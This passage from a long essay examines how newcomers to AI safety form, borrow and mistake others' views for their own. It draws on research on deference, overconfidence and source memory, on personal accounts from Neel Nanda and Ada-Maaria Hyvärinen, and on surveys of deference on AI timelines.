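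The best-known historical example of harm from too much communication has also become doubtful. For decades doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on acid, although bacteria cause most of them. On the usual account, researchers gave up the bacterial theory because a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in 1,180 people's stomachs, using a stain unsuited to detecting them. Zollman took this as a case of one misleading result spreading too widely. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, and treatments that reduced acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical examples will be hard to find.

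Withholding results is a poor remedy even where the effect occurs, because it deprives people of data when data is scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues would prefer that researchers keep investigating both theories even when one looks less promising, or require more evidence before treating a question as settled. Across these models, groups do seem to need to keep several options under consideration for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues this for many methods of group problem solving, including ones that depend on individual inertia or imperfect communication. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups can do better when members adopt a randomly chosen improvement on their current solution than when they always copy the best one available.

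The variety has to be temporary. If researchers start with extreme beliefs and see few of each other's results, they may never agree, however much evidence accumulates. The doctors also rescue the new drug by treating patients with it, and a doctor who merely believed in it would add nothing. Similarly, a newcomer who reads the standard essays and disagrees with them adds little unless the disagreement leads to an experiment or an argument that other people can check.

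### What mass deference does to a field

Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* lists several problems that affect whole groups. One is that deferential groups count the same evidence more than once, which amplifies cascades. The friend who heard 2030 and 2034 did this on a small scale. Another is that their members make the same mistakes and neglect the same possibilities, like Kitcher's crystallographers. The group also takes in less information if its members stop looking for it, as Bob might. In the queue, everyone receives a private signal without effort. But if studying an agenda takes months, people who expect to copy the majority may never do it, leaving no private signals to recover.

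Another problem on the list is that followers may infer a leader's beliefs from the leader's behaviour and get them wrong. If the leader is acting partly for public relations, followers may sincerely adopt a position the leader doesn't hold. Funders who rely on borrowed opinions instead of checking claims themselves also create openings for hype, fraud and power-grabbing. All of this gets worse when people choose whom to trust by looking at whom others already trust.

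Benson-Tilsen argues for the list but offers no measurements. One commenter said that deferring saves a lot of effort and probably makes people's beliefs more correct, as long as they defer to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. Another suggested that researchers who explore new ideas should defer mainly about what is worth investigating. When someone they trust holds a surprising view, they would make a note to look into the same evidence and judge it for themselves. This gives the field a second assessment of the evidence, which it wouldn't get if they simply agreed.

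### How much one more view is worth

Nanda accepts that independent thinking is good for the community but would put at most 5 per cent of his effort into that goal. A commenter on his post disagreed, recalling that the arguments for the long-term importance of AGI safety had been pretty underdeveloped about two years earlier. Since then, the commenter said, many more people had published their own views and the arguments had improved a lot.

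Nanda replied that the benefit might be large in total but small per person who tried. He also thought the relevant question was what the field would lose if the least enthusiastic people gave up. He guessed, though he wasn't confident, that a few people account for most of the impact and that those most willing to stop are the least likely to be among them. The two claims are compatible, since a field can gain a lot from its members' published arguments even if one more reluctant beginner would add little.

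How little depends on what the beginner adds to the views already there. Suppose a group of equally accurate people each estimate a date, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of n such estimates is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones:

| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
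|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, expanding a group from 100 people to 1,000 adds less than a tenth as much information as one independent estimate of the same quality as theirs. A single newcomer whose errors are independent of the group's, but typically twice as large, adds a quarter as much as that estimate, provided the group gives the newcomer's view the right weight. So a mediocre but independent view can be more useful to the field than hundreds of better ones that share the same errors.

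Nobody seems to have measured this correlation among people entering alignment. There is reason to expect it to be high on whether AI is an existential risk, because newcomers often read the same introductory material and those who find it unconvincing mostly don't enter the field.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how close the field's social and financial ties are. Funders linked to effective altruism dominate the field, and one of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. A small circle of these funders also supports programmes that train new researchers, including MATS, which pairs them with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where their colleagues are often also their friends and partners.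 The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

The article's clearest example of research clustering is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Natural language processing researchers complained that newcomers to the area don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. If Hendrycks is right, hundreds of apparently separate career choices partly reflect the judgement of a few people. But the cluster could also have formed because many people independently judged the work promising.

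These ties also have benefits. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Informal discussion lets researchers respond to new models within days, while even the quickest conferences take about three months. The reporting relies on interviews and examples, which can't establish how similar the researchers' beliefs are. *Big Picture AI Safety* also found a good deal of disagreement about how AI would develop and what would help. People in the field may choose quite varied agendas but agree much more on the premises that brought them into it.

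A beginner is most useful to the group where their information differs from everyone else's. Someone who has worked in chip manufacturing may know that a common assumption about supply is wrong. Someone from natural language processing may recognise a "new" method from a ten-year-old paper. A beginner without such a background can still write down an answer before reading the experts', repeat a widely cited experiment, or look for a missing step in a popular argument. Others can check whether the step is missing, so pointing it out can help the field even if the beginner is wrong about most other things.

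## How the demand for a view leads to anxiety or to hasty positions

Newcomers often hear more in the advice than the people giving it intend. They may conclude that they need a settled view before they start work, that they have to find the one right research agenda, and that relying on someone else's judgement is shameful. Newcomers who believe all three are stuck. They can't learn by working, because the view has to come first. They can't make a rough guess, because the wrong agenda would waste their career, and they can't borrow an answer from someone better informed. Some keep studying and never feel ready, while others settle on an answer hastily so that they can stop studying.

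### Everything before graduation

Nanda got stuck trying to form his own view as a student. In February 2022, when he was working at Anthropic, he recalled thinking that he had to find out for himself whether AI safety was a real problem, work out which research directions were useful, and then join the best one. Working on something because smart people endorsed it seemed low-status. But the smart people contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong about the problem he was trying to solve. He also wanted the answer before he graduated, in case he took a permanent research job and worked on something sub-optimal.

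He calls himself a fairly anxious person who is bad at dealing with uncertainty. The task felt impossible, and he came to dread the subject. Working in the field was unappealing anyway, since it meant learning new skills and choosing between a PhD and industry without a clear path in. He also had an easy alternative in quantitative finance, which he already knew he would enjoy.

He told the story again to 80,000 Hours in 2025 and said more about how he got out. He had planned to do a master's degree until the pandemic made that less attractive, and he had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. He said it took him "far too long" to notice that life sometimes has more than two options. He could try AI safety and go back to finance if it was terrible. So he took a year out for his three internships, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, DeepMind, and the Center for Human-Compatible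 AI in Berkeley.

He didn't much enjoy any of them, but he learned what people in the field did all day and became far more convinced that the problem was real and that he could do something useful about it. Meeting researchers had already helped, because they seemed sane, their work made sense to him, and he could picture himself doing it. One researcher at OpenAI told him that he too had started without clear views and had formed them over time by thinking about the problem and working in a research environment.

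At the end of the year Nanda had several offers. He chose Anthropic without being sure it was the best, and expected he could leave within a few months without hard feelings if it went badly. His views became clearer there, but after more than a year of full-time safety research he still described himself as very confused, and so had not met the condition that had nearly kept him out.

### Ways of not deciding

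Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen was better prepared than most newcomers to form a view of AI risk. She had a master's degree that covered machine learning and was working as an AI developer in Finland when, in 2018, she started going to a university effective altruism club. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), she describes avoiding an opinion for the next few years and then failing to form one when she tried.

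Her first answer was hasty, and a hasty position can be a way of putting the question off. In 2019 she borrowed *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, gave up on it, and told the club that she would worry about people misusing AI and leave the futuristic scenarios alone. This sounded intelligent, and she doesn't think anyone questioned it. But she did nothing about misuse, and she later admitted that one danger doesn't rule out another.

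When that stopped working, she told people that she didn't know enough about AI safety to have an opinion. This was true, but she could have learned more by reading, and she didn't much want to. Her next explanation was that she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem, so its importance didn't matter. A podcast episode seemed to confirm that she would need a PhD from a particular group at a top university. A computer science student in her club took the same passage to mean that motivated people didn't need a PhD. Later she decided that other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, were more likely, but then she noticed that she found catastrophes plausible only in fields she knew nothing about.

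For a while she also told herself that "AI" meant two different things. At work it was a limited tool that needed data and interfaces. In effective altruism it was something powerful that needed only more computation, and other people could worry about that. This theory broke down when she saw an advertisement for an AI safety bootcamp whose programme looked a lot like her daily work.

By 2021 she was helping to run effective altruism in Finland, and other people were treating her doubts as evidence about AI risk. One person told her they now took it less seriously because she didn't seem to think it was important. She hadn't settled on a view, yet someone was deferring to her. That persuaded her to read about AI risk until she either agreed with the people who were worried or understood why she didn't.

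Reading did not settle the question for her. She took the risk less seriously after finishing *Superintelligence*, partly because Bostrom discussed borrowing values from AIs built by aliens elsewhere in a multiverse. She liked Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* much better, and it persuaded her that people could approach the subject in meaningful ways, though the dangers still seemed far removed from any method she knew. Friends sent links that had impressed them, but these left her more confused. Eventually she asked people what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was roughly that they had started reading because they had always known it was important.

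She then took AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course run from Cambridge. As the weeks passed she talked more, and friends began to encourage her to write down her thoughts. After each meeting she felt relieved, as if she had got away with something, and the relief made her realise that she had been in an "AI safety compatible" mode, using the right slang and sounding more relaxed than she was about what future systems might do. In that mode she had trouble reaching her own intuitions, so new arguments changed the opinions she performed but not her real ones.

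She was also afraid of the answer. If AI safety was crucial, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, but she could live with that and would probably try to change jobs. She would gladly have pressed a button that made her deeply and rationally convinced of it. If it wasn't a priority, the movement she loved had made an enormous mistake. She would have to hide her opinion or risk losing people's cooperation, and she might have to leave. People had suggested that she was rejecting the arguments because she didn't want them to be true. She thought she mostly wanted to believe them, and knowing this gave her a reason to distrust any agreement she felt.

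So she asked her friends whether they would still be her friends if she stopped looking into it and assumed that AI safety wasn't important. After a few hours of talking, they said yes, and that they would still want her in the group, at least unless she began actively working against AI safety. They also thought plenty of people had fuzzy opinions. She concluded that the pressure to have a coherent view came largely from herself.

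By that standard she failed, but she had learned a good deal. She could now explain what was wrong with a claim in her own university's popular online course, that a superintelligent machine would be smart enough to know people don't want the whole planet turned into paper clips. She also objected to a passage in the safety course that described an AI as deceiving its human evaluators, because she thought the evaluators had just labelled images badly. The course's designer replied in the comments and rewrote the passage. The designer guessed that she was unconvinced largely because she was unusually rigorous. Several of her specific views were useful to other people, but she discounted them because she had not reached a view on the whole question.

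### How many people this happens to

Shah, who often encourages people to form inside views, asked Nanda what fraction of those who try have problems like these. Nanda wasn't sure but guessed "maybe 40%". He based this on people who had told him they found the process stressful or his posts useful, and he noted that this introduced a major selection bias. He added that forming an inside view is hard in itself, and more overwhelming for people who have tied it to their social identity, status or career plans.

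Nobody seems to have surveyed newcomers about this, so the evidence is testimony, which could be biased in either direction. Nanda hears disproportionately from people who struggled, but people who gave up and left the field are unlikely to have written about it. His guess and the two accounts show that the problem is real and can affect capable people, but not that it affects four newcomers in ten.

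### Why an early answer feels right

An answer brings relief even when it is wrong. In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) discuss people who investigate medicine or finance for themselves instead of following experts. They suggest that these people may be curious, may want a coherent picture because it makes a confusing world less frightening, or may want the standing in a group that expertise can bring. These are only possibilities, since they knew of no descriptive research on why people embrace the slogan "do your own research". But a newcomer who is anxious about AI and wants researchers to take them seriously could easily have all three motives.

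People also tend to be confident in the answer they reach. In *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), the psychologist David Dunning explains this as a result of ordinary thinking, without needing to invoke vanity or self-deception. People know enough to put together a reasonable answer to almost anything, and a wrong answer feels much like a right one. Americans asked in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun are about 80 per cent sure of their answer, but only 15 per cent get it right. Most reason sensibly that things are warmer near a fire and say summer, but the correct answer is winter.

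Building a model of AI risk produces the same experience on a larger scale. The student's tree of claims had a number in every box, and the numbers multiplied to a total, but it would have felt just as complete with a box missing. Hyvärinen sometimes asked AI safety enthusiasts to clarify a term they had been using comfortably, and they noticed that they weren't sure what it referred to.

In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), Carmen Sanchez and Dunning studied how quickly this sort of confidence develops. Four of their six studies gave people an unfamiliar task to learn, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from lists of symptoms. According to Park's *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning*, each person made 60 judgements, said how likely each was to be right, and immediately found out whether it was.

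In *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, the decision writer Annie Duke reports figures from an article by Sanchez and Dunning. The beginners were at first right about 55 per cent of the time but put their accuracy at only 50 per cent. After a few more correct diagnoses, they were still right less than 60 per cent of the time, but their estimate had jumped to 73 per cent. Sanchez and Dunning call this the "beginner's bubble". They traced it to error-filled theories that people enthusiastically formed after only a few cases. Further cases then challenged the theories, and confidence levelled off for a time while accuracy kept slowly improving. Later, confidence began to rise again.

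The other two studies found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. People's ratings of their own financial literacy rose sharply in young adulthood and then levelled off until late adulthood, while their actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily.

Park reports that feedback after every case didn't close the gap between confidence and accuracy over the 60 trials, even in a version that paid people for accurate answers. Chess players get some of the best feedback there is, and they are overconfident too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes a 2025 study of about 3,000 tournament players, who overestimated themselves by 89 points on the Elo scale that ranks them. By the standard Elo formula, a player 89 points stronger than an opponent would take about 63 per cent of the points in a match between them. The weakest players overestimated themselves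 most.

Courses can add to the illusion. Dunning and colleagues asked students whether they were familiar with made-up concepts in psychology and law. After a semester-long course on the subject, 83 per cent claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class. Dunning says some of the effect remained two years later. An introductory course on alignment also teaches a lot of vocabulary in a short time, so it could plausibly leave people with the same false sense of recognition.

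It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to newcomers in alignment. Nobody has run them on people studying AI risk, and confidence in one diagnosis is different from confidence in a whole account of the future. The averages also don't describe people like Hyvärinen, who read two books, took a course, and ended up no more certain. Where the comparison does hold, it is discouraging, because the volunteers saw dozens of cases that tested their bad theories in one sitting, whereas a newcomer with a bad theory about whether AGI will seek power may not see any for years.

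In a newspaper article, Dunning and the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argued that novices who research technical questions for themselves often end up more misled than informed. Their examples were climate change and vaccines, where there is an expert consensus. Experts are divided on AI risk, so a newcomer is less likely to reject an established truth and more likely to become far too sure of one side.

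### How a position hardens

Suppose the student had finished her course in the middle of the bubble. She writes a post arguing that interpretability is the only agenda likely to prevent a catastrophe, people praise it, and she gets a job in interpretability because of it. A year later she reads a good argument that some other agenda matters more. She could easily change her mind if she had kept her opinion to herself, but now she would have to contradict a post that people know her for and explain to her colleagues why she doubts the work they share, and she might have to find another job.

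She would be slower to notice the argument. Experiments on learning suggest that as people grow confident in a task, they change their beliefs less in response to feedback. The more accurate they feel, the less willing they are to pay for more feedback, whatever their real accuracy. Her job now also guides her reading, so most of the new evidence she sees is about interpretability. Most of the people she talks to have made the same choice. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he finds it a bit hard to hold a very different perspective from the people around him, though he can do it with active effort.

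Newcomers still have reason to publish their views, because the earlier arguments for independent views depend on people writing them down where others can check them. The damage comes from presenting a first guess as a settled conclusion, because any revision then looks like a retreat. If the student had written "I currently lean towards interpretability, mainly because of these two arguments", she would have got useful criticism and been free to change her mind.

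Nanda's specialism shows how much even a well-founded view may have to change. When he took up interpretability, researchers had found that some individual neurons in image-processing networks responded to curves. Later he took a small model trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic a clock uses, and used its parameters to work out the unexpectedly beautiful algorithm it had learned. He thought researchers might be able to extend this work until they understood everything important inside a model. He knew this could well fail, but the potential benefit seemed large enough to justify trying.

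By 2025 he had concluded that the ambitious version "just hasn't worked out very well" because the insides of models had proved too messy. He told 80,000 Hours that he no longer saw a realistic way to understand a model well enough to rule out hidden deception. He had come to favor probes, which he called a really simple, really boring technique. A probe is a basic statistical test that checks a model's internal numbers for one particular thing, such as whether the model has detected that a request is harmful. He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and he now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one.

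He formed his original view the way he recommends, through daily work alongside leading researchers, and within about four years he had changed his mind about what the whole field could achieve. A student who hopes to settle the same question before her first job is asking for something that several years of research didn't give him. He doesn't regret the attempt, and still thinks it was right to find out how far the ambitious version could go. He had treated it as a bet, so losing it didn't mean he had been foolish to make it. It probably helped that his new view still gave his team at Google DeepMind plenty to do, because deciding that the work was worthless would have been much harder.

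### Taking the pressure off

The student can guard against a hasty position by marking the gaps in her model, as she did when she wrote "sorry" beside the claims she took on trust. This also helps with anxiety, because it lets her leave the model unfinished. Trying to understand a view before judging it has a similar effect, because it delays the judgment. When Nanda talks to others, he tries to say which of his beliefs he is confident in, which are controversial, and which he has taken from someone else.

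But people can label only the gaps they know about, and beginners in the bubble miss the most. Dunning says he is the last person to ask about his own blind spots, and that his friends would be a better source. Those who most need help may not want it, and Dunning thinks ego does matter in this case. When he and his colleagues tested business students on emotional intelligence, told them their results and offered them a half-price book on the subject, 64 per cent of the top quarter wanted it, compared with only 20 per cent of the bottom quarter.

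A reversible choice removes the need to be certain first. Suppose a graduate thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI safety research is right for them. Ten years of it would be worth 10 units more than their other career if it is, and 5 units less if it isn't. Committing for the full ten years has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so they should stay away. Now suppose they can try it for one year, at a tenth of the gain or loss, and then either leave or stay for the other nine. The value depends on how often the year leads them to the right decision:

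| Chance that the trial year leads to the right decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.65 |
| 70% | 0.9 |
| 50% (no better than tossing a coin) | −0.3 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why Nanda's situation changed so much when he noticed that he could leave. Even if he was unsure about AI safety, he only needed a year that would teach him something.

After a year, though, someone will know whether they are good at the work and can stand doing it, but will have learned much less about whether AGI threatens humanity. Nanda also had a well-paid career to go back to. A person who supports a family, or whose visa depends on their job, may not be able to treat a year as an experiment. A choice also becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, as the student found after her post and her new job.

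Nanda also advises people who find the process really stressful to make it a low priority for a while. He warns against pushing what he calls the "Try Harder button", which means labelling something as important and relying on willpower to do it. Views take a long time to form, and in his experience much of that process happens without being forced. He thinks nobody should feel guilty or lose status for following the recommendations of more competent people.

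Permission from her friends helped Hyvärinen, but she went on looking for an answer. She felt that without one she couldn't let herself care about AI safety, only about estimating its importance. She then wanted to talk with someone who would explain their own beliefs without sending links or citing experts, and who would put up with her messy intuitions. This seems a better remedy than more reading, since she had already done the reading, but it depends on finding a patient person who isn't trying to win her over.

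By 2025 Nanda's advice to hesitant people had become blunter. He told 80,000 Hours that anyone who accepts that the problems are real but feels intimidated should "just do it now". When he was deciding, it wasn't clear whether there was any useful experimental work to do, but he thinks it is now clear that there is. This should make paralysis less common, because newcomers no longer have to work out from first principles what a job in AI safety would look like. It could also lead more people to hasty positions, because a person who feels that there is no time left has one more reason to take the first convincing answer.

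Some of the pressure may come from a demand that hardly anyone makes. Nanda argued that it is wildly impractical to form a view from first principles without deferring to anyone. Shah replied that this was clearly true, and that he didn't think anyone was advocating it. Both can be right, because newcomers may hear a stronger demand than researchers intend. An experienced researcher who says "form your own view" may mean that a newcomer should understand the main arguments and keep improving. An anxious student who can't see how much that researcher takes on trust may hear an instruction to take nothing on trust. Researchers could prevent some of this misunderstanding by naming a few things they have never checked themselves, as Shah did with the data behind Moore's law.

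## How borrowed opinions come to pass as one's own

A newcomer who thinks everyone else has formed their own view of AI risk has a reason to present a copied view as their own. Many people do this sincerely, because they don't realise they copied it.

A newcomer can pick up an opinion in a single conversation and later mistake it for their own. Suppose a well-known researcher tells a newcomer that human-level AI is about four years away. The researcher explains that it will take roughly 256 times as much computing power as developers use today, and that developers quadruple their computing power every year. The newcomer checks that 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 is 256, finds the argument convincing and adopts the date. A month later, a friend asks about timelines. The newcomer says "about four years" and goes through the calculation, and both of them take this for an independent view.

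But the newcomer checked only the multiplication and accepted the 256 and the quadrupling because of who said them. If a stranger had said the job needs 65,536 times as much computing power, the same arithmetic would have given eight years, and the newcomer would probably have asked where the figure came from.

In the comments on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), a forum user called Emrik wrote that when someone gives an AI timeline along with technical reasons, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they really used the reasons "as excuses to defer". Emrik thinks that what people take for gears-level evidence is nearly always at least partly testimony. Sam Clarke replied that he had done something like this "loads".

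Emrik thought listeners should follow an argument only as far as it leads after allowing for how it reached them, rather than moving straight to the speaker's conclusion. That means considering whether the speaker would have mentioned the counter-arguments, and how the listener came to be talking to this person. Someone who seeks out a specialist in short timelines will hear good arguments for short timelines. Emrik's own example was reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2014–15. Emrik felt that the case for unfriendly AI made sense, but was mostly deferring to Yudkowsky after noticing how much smarter he was.

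In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen regrets how they explained their work on decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, around 2016. They would say that it could show what kinds of agents are possible and eventually how to set an AI's values. A better answer would have been that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting, and Benson-Tilsen knew maths. The original explanation was also true, which is why such cases are hard to catch. People can give a good argument for a belief they came to hold for other reasons.

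### Forgetting where an idea came from

Memory makes this worse. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for 40 short ideas each on problems such as ocean plastic waste, with half of the ideas to come from a chatbot. The participants then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot half the time. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether each idea had been their own.

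| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Confidence out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 79 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 80 |

People could give only two answers, so the last row means that they claimed about 62 per cent of the chatbot's ideas as their own when they had written the sentence themselves. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

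The chatbot findings may not apply to ideas borrowed from researchers, because a chatbot isn't a respected researcher and people who remembered writing a sentence may have assumed that the idea behind it was theirs too. But Zindulka and colleagues also cite older research in which people unknowingly claimed each other's ideas after brainstorming together. A newcomer who paraphrases a researcher's argument is in much the same position. Nanda recommends paraphrasing because it exposes confusion, and it is still worth doing, but newcomers should note whose argument it was when they write it up.

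### Ten people and a survey

In October 2022, Clarke noticed that it had become fashionable to ask people for their AI timelines and to have an answer ready. He suspected that only a small fraction of those who answered had formed an independent impression. If so, people were treating each other's views as separate evidence when those views all came from the same ten or so people.

Besides cascades, Clarke worried that people who kept hearing the same views would think the community had pretty much worked out the question. He also worried that people who never discuss how they defer never have to check whether their method makes sense. He thought groups of friends might converge on similar AI timelines for no good reason. But he added that such clusters aren't always bad, since it is useful for different groups to do serious work on different assumptions.

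Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, once tried to trace a forecast to its source. In about 2018, over a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach some threshold. They believed it because smart people they trusted said so. A couple of those people had in turn heard it from other smart people, and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but a dozen people repeating his forecast didn't make it more reliable, and almost none of them could or would explain the reasoning.

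People can also borrow their rejection of a view from others. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described "anti-deference", in which people dismiss a critic because nobody in their own community takes him seriously. His example was Gary Marcus, who doubts that deep learning can produce AGI. People may even become more confident that AGI is near because Marcus says it isn't. This can feel like independent thinking, since it involves disagreeing with an expert.

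Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, then asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports answers from 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong. The two most frequent answers were the respondents themselves, meaning their own inside view, and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the main report on bio anchors. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well ahead of everyone else. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

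Clarke and McCaffary also grouped views that rest on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and bio anchors in one cluster, which they named after the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). They put Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo alone in a third.

These results only partly support the suspicion. Clarke found more variety among the people named, and more respondents who relied on themselves, than he had expected. But he also suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often. If so, the list had fewer independent sources than names.

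Anyone could take the survey, so the sample was self-selected. People with inside views had an extra reason to respond because, as Clarke put it, "it's cool to say you have inside views". A commenter thought that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they lacked one, and suggested the title "Who do people *claim* to defer to?" Clarke also acknowledged that the line between deferring and judging for oneself is vague, and respondents may have drawn it in different places. The newcomer who checked the multiplication could honestly have answered "myself", since respondents could report only the deference they noticed.

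The survey results are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe some users of two forums just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey. The more recent evidence is mostly opinion. In November 2025 Benson-Tilsen wrote that most of the resources for reducing existential risk were based on the presumption that AGI was less than ten years away, and that this was less of a consensus than it seemed. The claim about consensus could be right even if AGI does arrive within ten years, because it concerns how people formed that expectation.

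### Having to pretend

Some people know they don't really have a view but feel they have to act as if they did. John Wentworth wrote about them in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023). LARP is short for live-action role-playing, in which players act out characters. Impostor syndrome is the feeling that one's expertise is fake. Wentworth argues that this feeling, usually treated as a mistake, is correct in most cases, because people who have it have noticed that they don't understand why things in their field work. They aren't necessarily worse than their colleagues, since he thinks the typical person in most fields doesn't understand this either.

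Wentworth's example of someone who understands the obstacles in his field is Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for research on deep learning. Bengio co-wrote a paper on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The signals used to train these networks can grow or shrink at every step until they are useless. Someone might arrive at the paper's design by thinking about how to prevent this with fewer parameters, but would be unlikely to find it by trying things at random. Bengio doesn't know the answers in advance, but his model of the obstacles lets him say which one a proposal will run into. According to Wentworth, the median person in machine learning loads an existing model, adjusts it a bit and sees what happens.

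Wentworth thinks even a wrong model is better than none, and he doesn't assume that Bengio's are all correct. He compares research to walking around a dark room. One person remembers each spot where they bumped into something, but keeps hitting the same wall in new places because they haven't realised it is a wall. Another feels the surface, guesses which way the wall runs and plans a route around it. If they later reach out and feel nothing, they learn that the wall ends there or that they misjudged it, and change their expectations about the rest of the room.

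A commenter called TurnTrout asked Wentworth what evidence he had about the median person. Wentworth answered that it was mostly an overall impression from years of reading papers, course outlines and CVs and talking to people, and he gave an example of what he looks for. Training a network is like walking downhill in a landscape where height represents error. Training may go badly because the path follows a long, narrow valley, steep across and nearly flat along the bottom, so that each step mostly bounces between the sides. A researcher who thinks this is happening can measure how much steeper the ground is in one direction than another, try a method designed for narrow valleys, or check whether successive steps go back and forth. If the explanation is right, all three tests should support it.

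Another explanation is that training got stuck in a local minimum, a low point that isn't the lowest. On its own, this suggests little except restarting from a different point. It might still be true, but it connects fewer things that the researcher could check.

Some commenters disputed Wentworth's picture of the field. Thomas Kwa had seen plenty of papers with deep models behind them at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, probably well over 5 per cent. Kwa thought many researchers had models but sensibly trusted experiments more, and pointed out that a training method with a weaker mathematical justification sometimes beats a more principled one. Wentworth replied with a guess of 10 to 20 per cent, still a minority, and said that by "models" he had never meant mathematical justification. He argued that someone with no idea what was going wrong in training would probably have invented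 neither method. Tao Lin objected that the "median person" depends on whom one counts, since most of the researchers who build AI systems at companies like OpenAI understand deep learning about as well as Bengio does.

Louis Jaburi questioned the account of impostor syndrome. In his experience, not knowing something doesn't make him feel like an impostor, but comparing himself with people who know much more does. If he is typical, building a good model won't necessarily make someone feel less like an impostor, because others will still know more.

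All of these percentages are guesses, but Wentworth's main complaint doesn't depend on them. People get a degree or a job without learning the relevant models, and everyone then expects them to know those models. Pretending to know them works because only the few people who understand the subject can tell. But it stops people from learning, since they would first have to admit that they need to.

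Wentworth advises people who feel like impostors to see learning as their main job, and to say openly that they are at an early stage. They can do much of this learning during ordinary work. When an experiment fails mysteriously, for example, they should find out exactly why before trying something else. Another commenter, Steven, pointed out that deadlines often make the quick fix the sensible choice, so a person can be this thorough in only a few areas at a time.

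### Testing whether a view is one's own

The newcomer who expects human-level AI in four years can check how much of that view they actually hold.

Newcomers can start by rebuilding the argument in writing, without notes, some days after hearing it. They will probably remember the multiplication easily. If they can't say why the figure is 256, or how anyone would know, that step belongs in their claim tree as a "sorry", a placeholder for a reason they don't have.

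They can then try to predict how the researcher would answer a new question. If developers only doubled their computing power each year, it would take eight years, since 256 is 2⁸. If a new training method halved the amount needed, the date would come only six months sooner, because quadrupling every year means doubling every six months. The newcomer can work out both answers from the model. But they may have no idea what the researcher would say if asked whether more computing power is enough without new ideas, and this shows where their understanding stops. They learn more from failing this test than from passing it, because people can predict the answers of someone they think is wrong.

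Finally, the newcomer can name what would change their mind. If they would still say "four years" after growth in computing power slowed to a doubling each year, their date doesn't rest on the calculation. Their view is borrowed if they would change it only on hearing that the researcher had changed theirs.

*Tools for deferring gracefully* adds some quicker signs that people may be deferring, which Benson-Tilsen calls indicators rather than proof. They might associate an idea directly with a person, feel that it's something everyone knows, or be unable to picture the alternative. They might also feel nervous about saying the opposite, or slightly superior when explaining to an outsider what informed people think.

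An opinion is also suspect when the reasons for it keep changing but the conclusion doesn't. Benson-Tilsen often talks to people about reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in having children. Some raise a concern, concede that it doesn't hold up, and remain uncomfortable until they think of another one. Benson-Tilsen suspects that many of them are following their society's judgement and making up reasons because it would be awkward to say so. They may instead have a sound intuition that they can't yet put into words. Either way, the reasons they give aren't why they hold the view.

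Someone who passes all of these tests has a view of their own, even if every argument in it came from other people. It can still be lopsided if they have only talked to people on one side. They can check by trying to state the best case against it. If they can't, they need to talk to someone who disagrees.

### Saying whose opinion it is

People can't investigate everything, so most of their opinions will go on being partly borrowed. Clarke asks them to say whom they are deferring to and how, instead of just giving a date, and to ask others how they arrived at theirs. His examples include a person who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the bio anchors framework, and isn't sure they accept its assumptions. Another simply defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. The people in this account might say:

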